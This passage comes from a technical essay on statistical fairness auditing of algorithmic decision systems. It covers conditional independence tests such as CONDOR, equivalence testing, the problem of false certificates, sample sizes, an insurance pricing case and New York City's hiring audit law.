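and multiplies the tables for Z and R by M on both sides. The default ε is 0.001. A pattern that K_X weights by λ, its eigenvalue, keeps a fraction nε/(λ + nε) of its size. With 1,000 people this is 1/(λ + 1), so a broad pattern with λ = 99 shrinks to 1%, while a fine pattern with λ = 0.1 keeps 91%. CONDOR therefore removes smooth effects of the qualifications almost completely but leaves most of their abrupt or irregular effects.

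The auditor then turns the residual similarities K̃ into distances,

D_ij = K̃_ii + K̃_jj − 2K̃_ij

double-centres them and computes their distance correlation, which Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues call the Protected Attribution Score. It runs from 0 to 1. Because distance covariance and HSIC are equivalent, the result is the same as a normalised HSIC computed directly from the residual similarities. That is also how they define the kernel conditional test in their comparison. With the same kernels and the same ε, the two scores are identical, and any difference between the methods must come from the p-value.

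The score also behaves like a squared correlation, so doubling a small effect of the protected attribute roughly quadruples the score. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues warn that scores from different data sets are not comparable, so auditors cannot use the same tolerance for all of them.

CONDOR computes the p-value with a conditional randomization test, because an ordinary shuffle would break the link between the attribute and the qualifications as well as any link with the ranking. The auditor fits a model of the attribute given the task features, for example one that gives a 30% probability that an applicant with certain qualifications is a woman. The program draws new attributes for everyone from this model, keeps the features and ranking fixed, and recomputes the score. After 1,000 draws, the p-value is the share of scores at least as large as the original.

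Banerjee (2025) explains in *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* that this test has a valid false-alarm rate with any statistic if the model of the attribute is exactly right. The choice of statistic affects only the test's power. A poor model of the attribute can cause false alarms in CONDOR, but removing the effects of qualifications poorly therefore does not by itself cause them, because the same effects remain in the scores from the resampled data.

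### Opposite gaps that average out

Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues prove that the population score is zero under conditional independence. The score can also be zero without conditional independence, because it averages the dependence over all values of the task features. In an earlier example, one branch accepted 60% of men and 40% of women, and another of equal size had the opposite rates. Even with branch among the task features, the two gaps cancel and the population score for these yes/no decisions is zero.

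*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a dependence whose sign alternates as the conditioning variable changes. A test based on the average cannot detect this dependence with any amount of data, because the positive and negative parts cancel. The full version of the kernel conditional test can detect it, because it also weights each pair of people by the similarity of their conditioning values, which limits cancellation between regions of opposite sign. The bandwidth of that extra kernel has to match the scale on which the dependence changes. If it is too wide, the positive and negative parts cancel again, and if it is too narrow, each comparison uses too few people.

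### Direct and indirect influence

CONDOR tests only for dependence that remains after allowing for the task features. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues pair it with an ordinary HSIC test of the ranking against the attribute, and interpret the two results together:

| HSIC test | CONDOR | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | No influence |
| Dependent | Independent | Indirect influence, through the task features |
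| Dependent | Dependent | Direct influence |
| Independent | Dependent | Causally impossible |

They draw these conclusions from three assumptions: the task features affect the ranking, the ranking does not affect the task features, and nothing causes the protected attribute. They argue that, under these assumptions, a ranking that is independent of the protected attribute overall must also be independent of it among people with the same task features.

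In the income example, the relation between sex and income raises women's approval rate, the direct effect of sex lowers it, and the two effects cancel. The proof does not cover such cases because it relies on the inference that independence rules out any causal path. That inference requires a further assumption, called faithfulness, that effects along different paths do not cancel. Exact cancellation would rarely happen by chance in nature, but developers produce it on purpose when they train a system to equalise selection rates. An auditor of such a system should therefore take the result labelled impossible seriously.

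A finding of direct influence also depends on the auditor having all the relevant features. If an employer ranks applicants partly on an interview score that the auditor never receives, and the score differs by group, CONDOR can report direct influence even though the ranking never used the attribute. The interview may be biased, but that would be a separate finding from direct influence in the ranking.

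The other verdicts depend on taking a non-significant result as proof of independence, and a system is classed as having no influence only if it gets two such results. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues go further and call a CONDOR pass "strong empirical evidence" that changing someone's protected attribute would not change their position if their task features stayed the same. This claim is justified only if the test had high power.

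### Experiments with a known influence

In the synthetic experiments, 1,000 simulated people received a score that mixed a task component and a protected component:

score = (1 − β) × task component + β × protected component + noise

A ranking with β = 0 uses only the task features, so any β above zero means the protected attributes directly influence the ranking. A second setting, γ, controlled how closely the task features were related to the protected attributes. The experiments used either 5 task features and 2 protected attributes, or 10 and 5.

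At every value of γ, CONDOR gave high p-values when β was zero and low or borderline ones when β was above zero. The kernel conditional test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis in two cases with β = 0, and failed in the first design when γ was 1. Partial distance correlation rejected it almost everywhere, including in nearly all the cases without direct influence. A test based on conditional mutual information did about as well as CONDOR.

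At γ = 1, the formula that generates the data makes the task features unrelated to the protected attributes, but the discussion describes the features as containing all the information about those attributes. CONDOR's rejections for β above zero are correct under the formula but not under the discussion's description. The heatmaps show p-values rather than how often each test rejected in repeated samples, so they do not give auditors a false-alarm rate or a power figure to use in planning.

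Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues built rankings from two real data sets, COMPAS (6,172 defendants) and Adult (48,842 people). The task component was a model's prediction of reoffending or high income from the task features, and the protected component was a prediction from the protected attributes alone. As a control, they replaced the protected attributes with random noise. CONDOR correctly found no dependence at any β, while the kernel conditional test and partial distance correlation both rejected independence.

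The control shows that the competing tests' p-values are unreliable, at least as computed in this experiment. But it is an easy case for CONDOR, because noise is unrelated to the task features, so a model of it given those features is almost trivial to fit. An attribute that depends on the features in a complicated way is a more difficult case.

CONDOR's running time grew at the same rate as the kernel conditional test's. The mutual information test was faster, and partial distance correlation was much slower. That slowness was partly due to the software, since Kontemeniotis and colleagues ran a partial distance correlation test with 499 permutations on 50,000 records, with one column per variable, in about 15 seconds. In its basic form, CONDOR needs about n³ operations per resample. For 10,000 people and 1,000 resamples, that is a quadrillion operations, ten thousand times as many as an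 ordinary permutation test of HSIC needs. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues suggest standard low-rank approximations for large datasets. Leaving out the final division would also speed up the test, because the auditor could compute one combined matrix in advance and then use only about n² operations per resample.

### No reported influence below one half

For the COMPAS rankings, Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues report that all the methods found no influence when β was below 0.5, and they call this correct. But in their design the protected attributes directly affect the score whenever β is above 0, so a verdict of no influence is correct at most for β = 0 and misses the direct influence at higher values. At intermediate values, some verdicts were "indirect influence". These are also misses, because that verdict requires the conditional test to find no dependence.

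According to the chart's caption, however, the verdict changes from no influence near β = 0 to direct or indirect influence at higher values. If the caption is right, the tests are more sensitive than the discussion suggests, but if the discussion is right, they missed influences that could matter a great deal.

In a hypothetical ranking, the protected attributes alone predict a 40% risk of reoffending for one group and 52% for another of equal size. Predictions from the task features are unrelated to group and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the score gives the protected-attribute prediction a weight of β = 0.4 and the task-feature prediction a weight of 0.6, with no added noise, the groups' average scores differ by 4.8 points, and the standard deviation within each group is 9 points. About 61% of the higher-risk group and 39% of the other would be in the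 top half of the ranking. A simple comparison of averages would need about 110 people to detect this difference with 80% power.

If the tests missed the dependence at β = 0.4 with 6,172 people, it would therefore mean that the protected component was far weaker than in this example, that the added noise was much larger, that the audit used only a small part of the file, or that the tests had little power. β also differs from the protected component's share of the influence on the ranking. In the hypothetical example, even β = 0.5 gives that component only about 14% of the variance in the scores, because predictions from group membership vary less than predictions from individual features.

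The verdict at β = 0 is doubtful too. If the task features include prior offences, a ranking based only on those features should still depend on race, so the correct verdict would be indirect influence. The HSIC test would miss this only if it failed to detect an ordinary unconditional dependence between the ranking and race.

On the Adult dataset, all the methods except the mutual information test indicated direct influence, which Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues attribute to the strong link between the protected attributes and income. If the methods also indicated direct influence at β = 0, that result is a false alarm, because the score then uses only the task features.

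In a final experiment, they treated the recorded outcomes of five data sets as rankings and audited them. The verdict was no influence for most protected attributes, but direct influence for race in the Adult data. However, Pelegrina and colleagues had found such a strong association between race and reoffending in COMPAS that a test on about 6,000 people would almost certainly detect it. A verdict of no influence for race in that data set would therefore be evidence that the test was weak rather than that the outcome was fair.

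### Why every conditional test needs assumptions

Shah and Peters proved that if the conditioning factors are continuous, no test of conditional independence can be both valid and useful without further assumptions. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds, then its power is at most 5% against every continuous distribution in which conditional independence fails, at any sample size. Ordinary independence tests are much less limited, because they must miss some kinds of dependence but can detect others.

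He and colleagues illustrate the reason with a conditioning variable whose thirtieth decimal place affects two other variables. Those two appear to depend on each other, and the conditioning variable seems irrelevant, but they are independent given its exact value. In an audit, there may be no two applicants with exactly the same income. A ranking that seems to favour men among people with similar incomes could in principle follow a very fine pattern in income that happens to differ between men and women. No finite sample can rule this out, so a test cannot detect bias in any system if it must never wrongly flag a system like this one.

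An auditor can reasonably dismiss a pattern in the thirtieth decimal place, but doing so is an assumption about how smoothly people and decisions vary with the factors. For the residual test of Shah and Peters, the assumption is that both regressions are accurate enough. Roughly, the product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n. If each regression has a mean squared error equal to 1% of the residual variance, and the two errors line up as badly as possible, a test at the 5% level has these approximate false-alarm rates:

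| Records | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 89% |

A larger dataset makes a false finding of dependence more likely unless the regressions also become more accurate. A study by He and colleagues found the same problem in the kernel conditional test. In one simulation, the test's false-alarm rate was 21% instead of 5% when the same feature determined both the averages and the dependence, and 10% when different features did. Choosing the kernel to maximise power can make this worse, because the chosen kernel may pick up regression errors instead of real dependence. Splitting the data into training and test sets does not solve the problem.

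CONDOR avoids the theorem by relying on a model of the attribute given the task features. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable when this distribution is known. Banerjee reports that advocates of the approach have in mind genetic experiments and clinical trials, where researchers often know a good deal about the distribution. In an audit, nobody assigns race or sex at random given qualifications, so the auditor has to estimate the model. Applicant records without decisions can help with the estimate, because the model does not involve the ranking. The auditor can also check the model on people left out of the fitting. Among applicants with a predicted probability of 30% of being women, about 30% should be women. This check can reveal a badly wrong model, but not a very fine pattern that the model misses.

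The theorem does not apply when the factors take only a few values. If the parties can agree on a short list of factors, such as licence class and three levels of experience, the auditor can shuffle decisions among records with the same combination of values. If the records are independent, this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level, and the auditor does not need to model the attribute.

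## What a passed test can certify

To issue a certificate, an auditor needs a rule that turns a test result into a verdict on the system. If the rule treats every non-significant result as a pass, a company with a real disparity is more likely to get a certificate when it supplies less data. Other rules put the burden of proof on the company, but they need much larger samples.

### False certificates under a significance rule

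A false certificate is a pass given to a system whose true disparity exceeds the tolerance. The procedure that Tang and colleagues published in February 2026 passes any system with a p-value of at least 0.05. It tests for zero disparity, so its implied tolerance is zero, and every pass for a system with a true disparity is a false certificate. The rate of false certificates among systems with a true disparity is therefore 100% minus the test's power.

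In the running example, the test's power is 35%, so about 65% of audits end in a false certificate. The table gives this rate for other files of 1,000 decisions, where the system selects 50% of the larger group and a lower percentage of the smaller one.

| Gap | Equal groups | 10% minority | 2% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 65% | 84% | 93% |
| 10 points | 11% | 52% | 86% |
| 20 points | Under 0.1% | 3% | 57% |

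In a file of 1,000 people, a 2% minority is 20 people. A system that selects 40% of them and 50% of everyone else still passes the independence test in 86% of audits.

A certificate's strength as evidence also depends on how often fair systems receive one. Suppose half of all audited systems have no disparity and the other half have the 5-point gap between groups of equal size. The rule certifies 95% of the first half and 65% of the second, so the probability that a system has the gap falls from 50% before the test to 41% if it passes. For the 10-point gap against a 2% minority, the probability falls from 50% to 47%.

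Tang and colleagues simulated how often the certification procedure's confidence region contains the true disparities. With two groups and 2,000 records, it did so in about 95% of runs, the intended rate, compared with 90% for an older bootstrap method. This is good evidence that the procedure seldom fails a fair system by mistake. These simulations did not measure how often a system with a disparity passes.

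The procedure can also test several groups at once, but this makes false certificates more common. Suppose one group has a disparity that a test of that group alone would detect with 80% power. If the auditor adds nine separate groups without any disparity, the joint test has to allow for chance variation in all ten, and its power falls to a little over 40%. The false certificate rate therefore rises from 20% to nearly 60%.

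### Proving a violation and screening for one

In a later paper, three of the same four authors developed a method with an explicit tolerance. Tang and colleagues assume that a group's disparity lies between zero and the tolerance, then test whether the data contradict this assumption. The strict version of their test, which they call violation certification, computes a lower bound for the disparity and declares a violation only if that bound exceeds the tolerance. The test falsely declares a violation in 5% of audits when the true disparity equals the tolerance. When the disparity is smaller, false declarations become rarer as the sample grows.

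This protects companies from false accusations, but many real violations go unproved. With the running example's 1,000 decisions and a tolerance of 5 points, about 52% of audits would fail to find a violation in a system with a 10-point gap.

Their analysis of COMPAS, the risk score for criminal defendants, shows the same problem in real data. Among people rated high-risk, African-American defendants went on to reoffend at a higher rate than Caucasian defendants, and the lower bound for the difference, at 90% confidence, was 2.51 percentage points. The method therefore certifies a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3. Yet the published bounds imply a best estimate of about 3.9 points, which exceeds the 3-point tolerance. The bounds are also somewhat too tight, because the calculation treats the rate for Caucasian defendants as known when it is estimated from the same data.

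For early warning, Tang and colleagues offer two screening tests that are more sensitive than the strict test. In a simulation with 1,000 records divided among 26 groups, every group exceeded the tolerance by the same moderate amount. The strict test detected 12% of these violations, and the more sensitive of the two screening tests detected 46%. But that screening test also raised false alerts. It flagged at least one group in 30% of simulated audits when no group had any disparity, and in 90% when every group was exactly at the tolerance.

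Some of these alerts contain no information about fairness. The screening tests pair up members of the same group and combine two quantities, one based on the differences within pairs and one on the sums. The differences average zero however large the group's disparity is, so in large samples they trigger an alert in 5% of audits at random. The sums enter only when the estimated disparity is clearly above the tolerance. With the settings in the paper, the more sensitive test raises an alert in 12.6% of audits when the disparity equals the tolerance. An ordinary one-sided test with its cut-off set to give the same 12.6% would be better, with about a 60% chance of detecting a violation that the screening test detects 52.5% of the time in large samples.

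Neither the strict test nor the screening tests can show that a company complies, because compliance is their null hypothesis. Showing compliance requires swapping the null and alternative hypotheses, and Tang and colleagues leave a powerful screening procedure of that kind to future research.

### The optimist's and the pessimist's test

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) describe the two possible starting points. The optimist presumes that a model is fair until the data prove otherwise, and the pessimist presumes that it is unfair until the data prove otherwise. They themselves require a minimum level of performance for every group, such as 70% accuracy, instead of equality between groups.

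For a group of 1,000 people, the choice between the optimist and the pessimist makes little difference. The optimist passes the model if its accuracy in the sample is at least about 68%, and the pessimist passes it if its accuracy is above about 72%. For a group of 20, the optimist passes a model that is correct for 11 of them, while the pessimist requires 17.

Equivalence testing applies the pessimist's approach to a difference between groups. Drug regulators have long used it to check that two versions of a medicine have nearly the same effect on the body, and *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* adopts it for audits. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests:

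1. The auditor fixes a tolerance T, here 5 percentage points in either direction.
2. The first test starts from the hypothesis that the gap is +T or more, and the second from the hypothesis that it is −T or less.
3. The auditor runs each test at the 5% level, and the system passes only if the data reject both hypotheses.

This is the same as computing a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checking that it lies entirely between −T and +T. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests uses a 5% significance level. Since the true gap can't be too high and too low at once, a system with a gap at or beyond the tolerance passes in at most about 5% of audits. That limit holds whatever the file's size, if the normal approximation behind the interval is accurate.

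In the running example, the observed gap is 5 points with a standard error of about 3.2, so the 90% interval runs from −0.2 to 10.2 and the system doesn't pass. No system with selection rates near 50% could pass with 500 people per group, because even identical observed rates would give an interval from −5.2 to 5.2, slightly wider than the tolerance band.

The protocol in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* therefore has three verdicts. A system passes if the whole interval is inside the band and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval crosses an edge of the band, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass and should lead to more data collection. The 1,000 decisions receive this third verdict.

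The next table gives the chance that a system receives a certificate under each of the two rules, for equal groups, selection rates near 50% and a tolerance of 5 points.

| True gap | Decisions | Significance rule | Equivalence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,000 | 95% | 0% |
| 0 points | 10,000 | 95% | Over 99% |
| 3 points | 1,000 | 84% | 0% |
| 3 points | 10,000 | 15% | 64% |
| 7 points | 1,000 | 40% | 0% |
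| 7 points | 10,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A company with an acceptable 3-point gap does best by supplying few records under the significance rule but many under the equivalence rule. Himmelreich and colleagues address such incentives by requiring that any fairness measure not discourage a company from collecting data about minorities.

### The sample a pass requires

The size of the sample for an equivalence test depends on how far the true gap is from the edge of the band. For a system with no gap at all, 80% power to pass requires

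n ≈ 8.56 × q(1 − q) / [p(1 − p)T²]

where p is one group's share of the file and q the overall selection rate. The number 8.56 is (1.645 + 1.282)². The first term comes from the 5% level of each test. The second is larger than the usual 0.84 because chance can push the interval over either edge, and the auditor must allow for a 10% risk on each side.

If the true gap is not zero, nearly all the risk is at the nearer edge. The number then falls to about 6.2, but the distance to that edge replaces T in the formula. The requirements below assume a tolerance of 5 points and selection rates near 50%.

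| True gap | Equal groups | 10% minority | 2% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3,400 | 9,500 | 44,000 |
| 2 points | 6,900 | 19,000 | 88,000 |
| 4 points | 62,000 | 172,000 | 789,000 |

A company whose system has a 4-point gap complies with the tolerance but may never have enough records to prove it. Its only options are to collect more data, reduce the gap or persuade whoever set the tolerance to widen it. With 1,000 decisions, even a system with no gap has an 80% chance of passing only if the tolerance is at least 9 points when the groups are the same size, or 33 points when one group makes up 2% of the decisions.

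The sample-size formula in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* gives a smaller number for the first row because it allows for only one of the two edges. An auditor who used it for a system with no gap would plan for about 2,500 decisions, split equally between the groups, and the system would have a 60% chance of passing instead of 80%. The error does not create false certificates, but it increases the number of fair companies left without a verdict.

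### Thirty-four car insurers in Illinois

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* applies the three-verdict rule to car insurance premiums that ProPublica journalists collected from 34 insurers. Each insurer quoted an annual premium in up to 923 zip codes for the same driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. In the 104 zip codes where at least half the population is non-white, premiums averaged $482, about 35% more than the $356 average elsewhere, while the average cost of claims was only about 12% higher.

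For each insurer, a regression predicted the logarithm of the premium from three variables: whether the zip code had a non-white majority, the state's figure for claim costs, and whether the zip code was in Chicago. This tests conditional demographic parity, with claim costs and location as the legitimate factors. To pass, an insurer needed a premium ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 and a premium difference of no more than 5% of the average premium, or $18.51.

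All 34 insurers failed. After allowing for the two factors, premiums were 9% to 43% higher in majority-non-white zip codes, or $34 to $158 a year. Even for the insurer with the smallest difference, the lower end of the 90% interval was about $28.

The verdicts depend heavily on the choice of tolerance. If the ratio had been the only criterion, the published intervals would give 9 failures, 17 passes and 8 cases with too little information to decide. Half the insurers would have been certified while charging between 9% and 20% more in those zip codes.

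The data are too limited for conclusions about any one company. They cover neighbourhoods, not individual customers, and quotes for a single profile, not prices paid. The claim figures are averages across all insurers for 2012 to 2014, while the premiums date from 2017. Approved pricing factors missing from the data may explain part of the differences. The 34 results are also not independent evidence. For example, two State Farm companies have identical ratios and intervals.

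The same work shows how a miscalculated standard error can produce a set of false certificates. A second test checked for proxy discrimination, in which a permitted variable stands in for race. It compared the coefficient on claim costs in two regressions, one with an indicator for a non-white majority and one without. Both regressions use the same prices, so most of the error in the two coefficients is shared and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Standard practice treats the coefficients as independent and adds their variances, which overstates the standard error of the difference.

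The correct standard error was on average 92% smaller than the one from the usual formula. All 34 changes were significant with the corrected formula, and none were with the usual one. For 16 insurers, the change also exceeded the 10% that the protocol requires for a finding. One of them, Farmers Automobile, had a 22% change in its coefficient, but its test statistic was only 1.07 with the usual formula, compared with 12.59 after the correction. If every non-significant result counted as a pass, all 16 insurers would have passed because of the mistake in the formula.

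### One certificate for many groups

A company usually wants a certificate that covers all its applicants rather than a single comparison. To certify that every group is within the tolerance, the auditor can test each group at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. The company gets the certificate only if every group passes, and a group that violates the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of passing its test, so the chance of a false certificate is also at most 5%.

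Even a fair company can have difficulty passing every test. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test for ten separate groups, its chance of passing all ten is about 11%. Raising that overall chance to 80% takes about 1.8 times as many records per group.

A certificate that lists the groups that passed, or gives a bound for each, requires a different guarantee. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) compute bounds that hold for all groups simultaneously with 95% probability. They use the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original records with replacement. For each sample, they record the largest error in any group's estimated disparity, and the 95th percentile of these errors determines the margin.

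Small groups make this hard because their estimates vary so much that they dominate the largest error. A single margin for all groups would have to be wide enough for the smallest. Cherian and Candès first gave small groups less weight, but the bounds for those groups became too loose to be useful. In their final version, the margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval. This square-root rule holds only for groups above a chosen share of the file, 1% in their example. For a group a quarter of that size, the margin is about eight times as wide as the rule would give.

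Cherian and Candès, for example, tested a model that predicts a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Using 4,000 simulated records, they checked how often it did so in 1,275 overlapping groups, each defined by an interval of the input variable. They concluded with 95% confidence that the predicted range contains the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2. An auditor could certify a minimum selection rate for every age range in the same way.

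They consider a false certificate more serious than a false accusation, so they apply a looser standard when flagging groups for possible harm. In the COMPAS data, they examined 58 combinations of race, sex and age, and flagged those whose false positive rate seemed to be more than 5 points above average. Their method guarantees only that, on average, about 10% of the flags are mistaken. Tang and colleagues require stricter evidence to formally find a violation. The two positions are compatible if an unflagged group remains uncertified until its own bound is within the tolerance.

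### Why a ceiling on distance correlation does not work

An auditor might hope to use distance correlation as the measure of compliance, for instance by passing any system whose value is below 0.05. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, so such a ceiling looks strict. But for a yes/no decision and two groups it equals the phi coefficient, which depends on the sizes of the groups as well as the gap between them. With an overall selection rate of 50%, the largest gap that the ceiling permits is

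d = 0.05 × 0.5 / √[p(1 − p)]

| Smaller group's share | Largest gap permitted | Distance correlation of a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 0.100 |
| 10% | 8 points | 0.060 |
| 2% | 18 points | 0.028 |
| 0.5% | 35 points | 0.014 |

A system with a 10-point gap fails if the groups are equal in size and passes if the disadvantaged group makes up 2% of the file. The company could therefore pass by adding majority applicants to the data. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise the same flaw in a fairness measure by Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. If a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the file, the weighted gap is 0.007. If the auditor collects more data until the group makes up 20%, and both accuracy figures stay the same, the weighted gap rises to 0.14, so the company benefits if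 the group stays undersampled.

When selection rates are low, a small gap between groups can also be a large relative difference. If an employer hires 2% of applicants from two equal groups, a ceiling of 0.05 permits a gap of 1.4 percentage points. The hiring rates could then be 2.7% and 1.3%, which would make members of one group about half as likely to get the job.

The sample value also varies by chance. With 1,000 decisions and two equal groups, it exceeds 0.05 in about 11% of files even when the decisions are independent of group. An auditor who wants a ceiling should therefore set it in percentage points or as a ratio, and compare it with a confidence interval for each group.

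Kernel tests with a tolerance have a similar problem with units. In *Testing for Causal Fairness*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) change a person's protected attribute in the input to a model and compare the distribution of outputs before and after. Their kernel-based measure of the difference runs from 0 to 1, and they accept a model as fair if the measure is not significantly above a chosen limit ε. They argue that an exact test is too strict because it would fail a model that gives men an average rating of 73% and women 73.5%.

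A sensible limit is hard to choose. For a yes/no decision and a kernel that only distinguishes equal from unequal outputs, a difference of 5 percentage points gives a value of about 0.002, because the measure depends on the square of the difference. A limit of 0.05 would allow a difference of about 27 points.

The null hypothesis is again that the model is close enough to fair. The test rejects it only if the estimate exceeds ε by a margin that is larger for smaller samples, so scarce data still favour a pass. Fu and colleagues derive the approximate distribution of their estimate when the true value equals ε, so an auditor could reverse the test and require the estimate to be below ε by the same margin. Even then, a pass would concern only the direct effect of the attribute. If a lender's model uses postcode but not race, changing the recorded race changes no output, and the model is certain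 to pass.

### Systems trained on the audit statistic

Developers can also train a system on an audit statistic, as Huang and Liu do with their distance covariance penalty. *MMD-B-Fair* (Deka and Sutherland, 2023) trains a model on the power of the test itself. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel measure of the difference between two distributions that is closely related to HSIC. Training minimizes the estimated chance that a test would tell two protected groups apart, while keeping a high chance of distinguishing people by the outcome the model should predict.

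Training a system to reduce distance correlation or HSIC can make it fairer. But passing a test based on the same statistic is then weaker evidence of independence than it would be if the developers had ignored the test, because any remaining dependence is likely to be in patterns to which the statistic gives little weight.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that without a penalty the selection rate would follow a wave of height a₀ across the age range, and that moving away from this wave costs accuracy in proportion to the square of the change. If the statistic gives the wave a weight w, training chooses the height a that minimises

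(a − a₀)² + μwa²

where μ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is a = a₀ / (1 + μw). The next table uses the weights of distance covariance from the earlier example and a penalty strong enough to remove 90% of the slowest wave.

| Selection rate from youngest to oldest | Weight | Share of the wave left after training |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 100% | 10% |
| Falls, rises | 25% | 31% |
| Falls, rises, falls | 11% | 50% |
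| Changes direction nine times | 1% | 92% |

In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, distance correlation had 79% power against the first wave and 9% against the third. Training removed almost all of the first wave but only half of the third, and the test can hardly detect the half that remains.

Deka and Sutherland note that a model trained against a single Gaussian kernel can retain information about the protected group at a scale the kernel does not cover. They therefore train against a grid of kernels with different bandwidths, and report fairer results than with one kernel. Ideally, no kernel could separate the groups, but searching over all kernels during training is much harder.

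The auditor should use a test that the developers did not train against. If the developers penalised distance covariance, a comparison of selection rates at the actual cut-off, a narrow-bandwidth HSIC test or a classifier that guesses the group would be more informative than a distance correlation test. The audit data must also be new. If they include training records, the usual p-value is not valid, because the developers adjusted the outputs to make the statistic small on those records.

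### Choices left to the company

An equivalence test limits false certificates only if the company can't choose among results. Suppose a company audited under the significance rule draws several samples of 1,000 decisions each and submits the first that passes. With the 5-point gap of the running example, its chance of a certificate rises from 65% with one sample to 88% with two and 96% with three. With a 10-point gap, it rises from 11% with one sample to about 70% with ten. Under the equivalence rule, a system whose gap is exactly at the tolerance has a 5% chance of passing a single audit, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

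Removing records is an even more effective way to pass the test. A system that selects 50% of one group and 43% of the other, with 5,000 people in each, has a gap of 7 points and would almost certainly not pass with a tolerance of 5 points. If the company leaves out 500 of the rejected applicants from the second group, perhaps as "incomplete applications", that group's selection rate rises to 47.8%. The 90% interval for the gap then runs from 0.5 to 3.9 points, and the system passes. No statistical test on the remaining records can reveal the omission, so the auditor has to compare the file with an independent count, such as the number of applications that arrived each month.

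Choices about the attribute and the test can also change the result. In the earlier examples, a company could hide a disparity by merging two groups with opposite gaps, or raise its chance of passing from 22% to 62% by choosing a different bandwidth. The protocol in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* requires the auditor to fix all such choices before looking at the data. The auditor also collects all price quotes within a short period, records the model version, and stores the complete data with a digital fingerprint that would expose later changes.

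The auditor can fix the plan in advance without showing it to the company, by depositing it with a third party and publishing it with the result. This prevents the auditor from changing the test to suit the data, and prevents the developers from training the system to pass that particular test.

### Contents of a certificate

A certificate with only the word "fair" and a p-value leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to judge how much it establishes. The table lists this information, with entries for a hypothetical employer whose system passes an equivalence test.

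| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and period | Version 3.1, all decisions from January to June |
| Source of the records | Exported by the company, total checked against the application portal, 40 records excluded and reasons listed |
| Fairness criterion | Demographic parity, with no legitimate factors |
| Attribute and coding | Sex as stated by applicants, two categories, 1% not stated |
| People in each group | 5,000 and 5,000 |
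| Tolerance | 5 percentage points in either direction, set by the regulator before the audit |
| Test | Two one-sided tests at the 5% level, in a plan deposited before the data arrived |
| Result | Selection rates of 50% and 48%, gap of 2 points, 90% interval from 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Verdict | Pass |
| Chance of a pass if the true gap equals the tolerance | 5% |
| Groups without a verdict | Combinations of sex and age, too few records |
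| Earlier audits and fairness training | One earlier audit with insufficient information, no fairness penalty in training |

The interval is the most useful entry, because a reader who prefers a different tolerance can check the result against it. This employer would also pass with a tolerance of 4 points but not with 3. For scores, ages and other attributes with many values, the certificate should also list the patterns the test could have detected and its power against each. Without this information, a pass on distance correlation would seem to rule out disparities that the test had little chance of finding.

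The list of groups without a verdict matters most to small minorities. Under the significance rule, they would have appeared among the groups that passed, and their members could not have told a pass from the lack of a verdict.

A certificate applies only to the model version and the applicants that the auditor tested. If the employer retrains the model or starts recruiting from a different population, the old interval no longer describes the system, so the certificate should state which changes invalidate it.

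## What bias-audit rules ask for

The rules for auditing deployed systems require much less than the certificate in the previous section. None of the rules in the table below mentions distance correlation or HSIC. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analyses 116 audits published under New York City's hiring law and reports no use of either statistic.

| Rules | Required calculation | Attributes | What a good result rests on | Omnibus test |
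|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selection rates and their ratios | Sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations | No pass mark | Permitted as an extra |
| US four-fifths guideline | Selection rates and their ratios | Sex, race and ethnicity | A ratio of 0.8, with allowance for significance | Permitted as evidence of significance |
| Colorado and New York State, insurance | Regressions of prices on group and risk factors | Protected groups | Significance or a tolerance | Beside the point unless it is conditional |
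| EU AI Act | None specified | Grounds covered by EU discrimination law | No numerical standard | Permitted |

### Ratios without a pass mark in New York City

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers automated tools that outweigh or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

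The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each category of applicants, which is the category's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. Auditors do this for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. These categories don't include age, so the rule never requires the kind of test in which distance correlation has an advantage over a comparison of rates.

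For the 1,000 decisions of the running example, the published ratio would be 0.90. The summary must state the number of applicants in each group, but it doesn't have to include a p-value or confidence interval. A reader who knows some statistics could work out that the true gap may be anywhere from −1 to 11 percentage points.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 still complies. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a different city agency enforces them. Because the required calculations are only a minimum, an auditor may add an HSIC test or a confidence interval.

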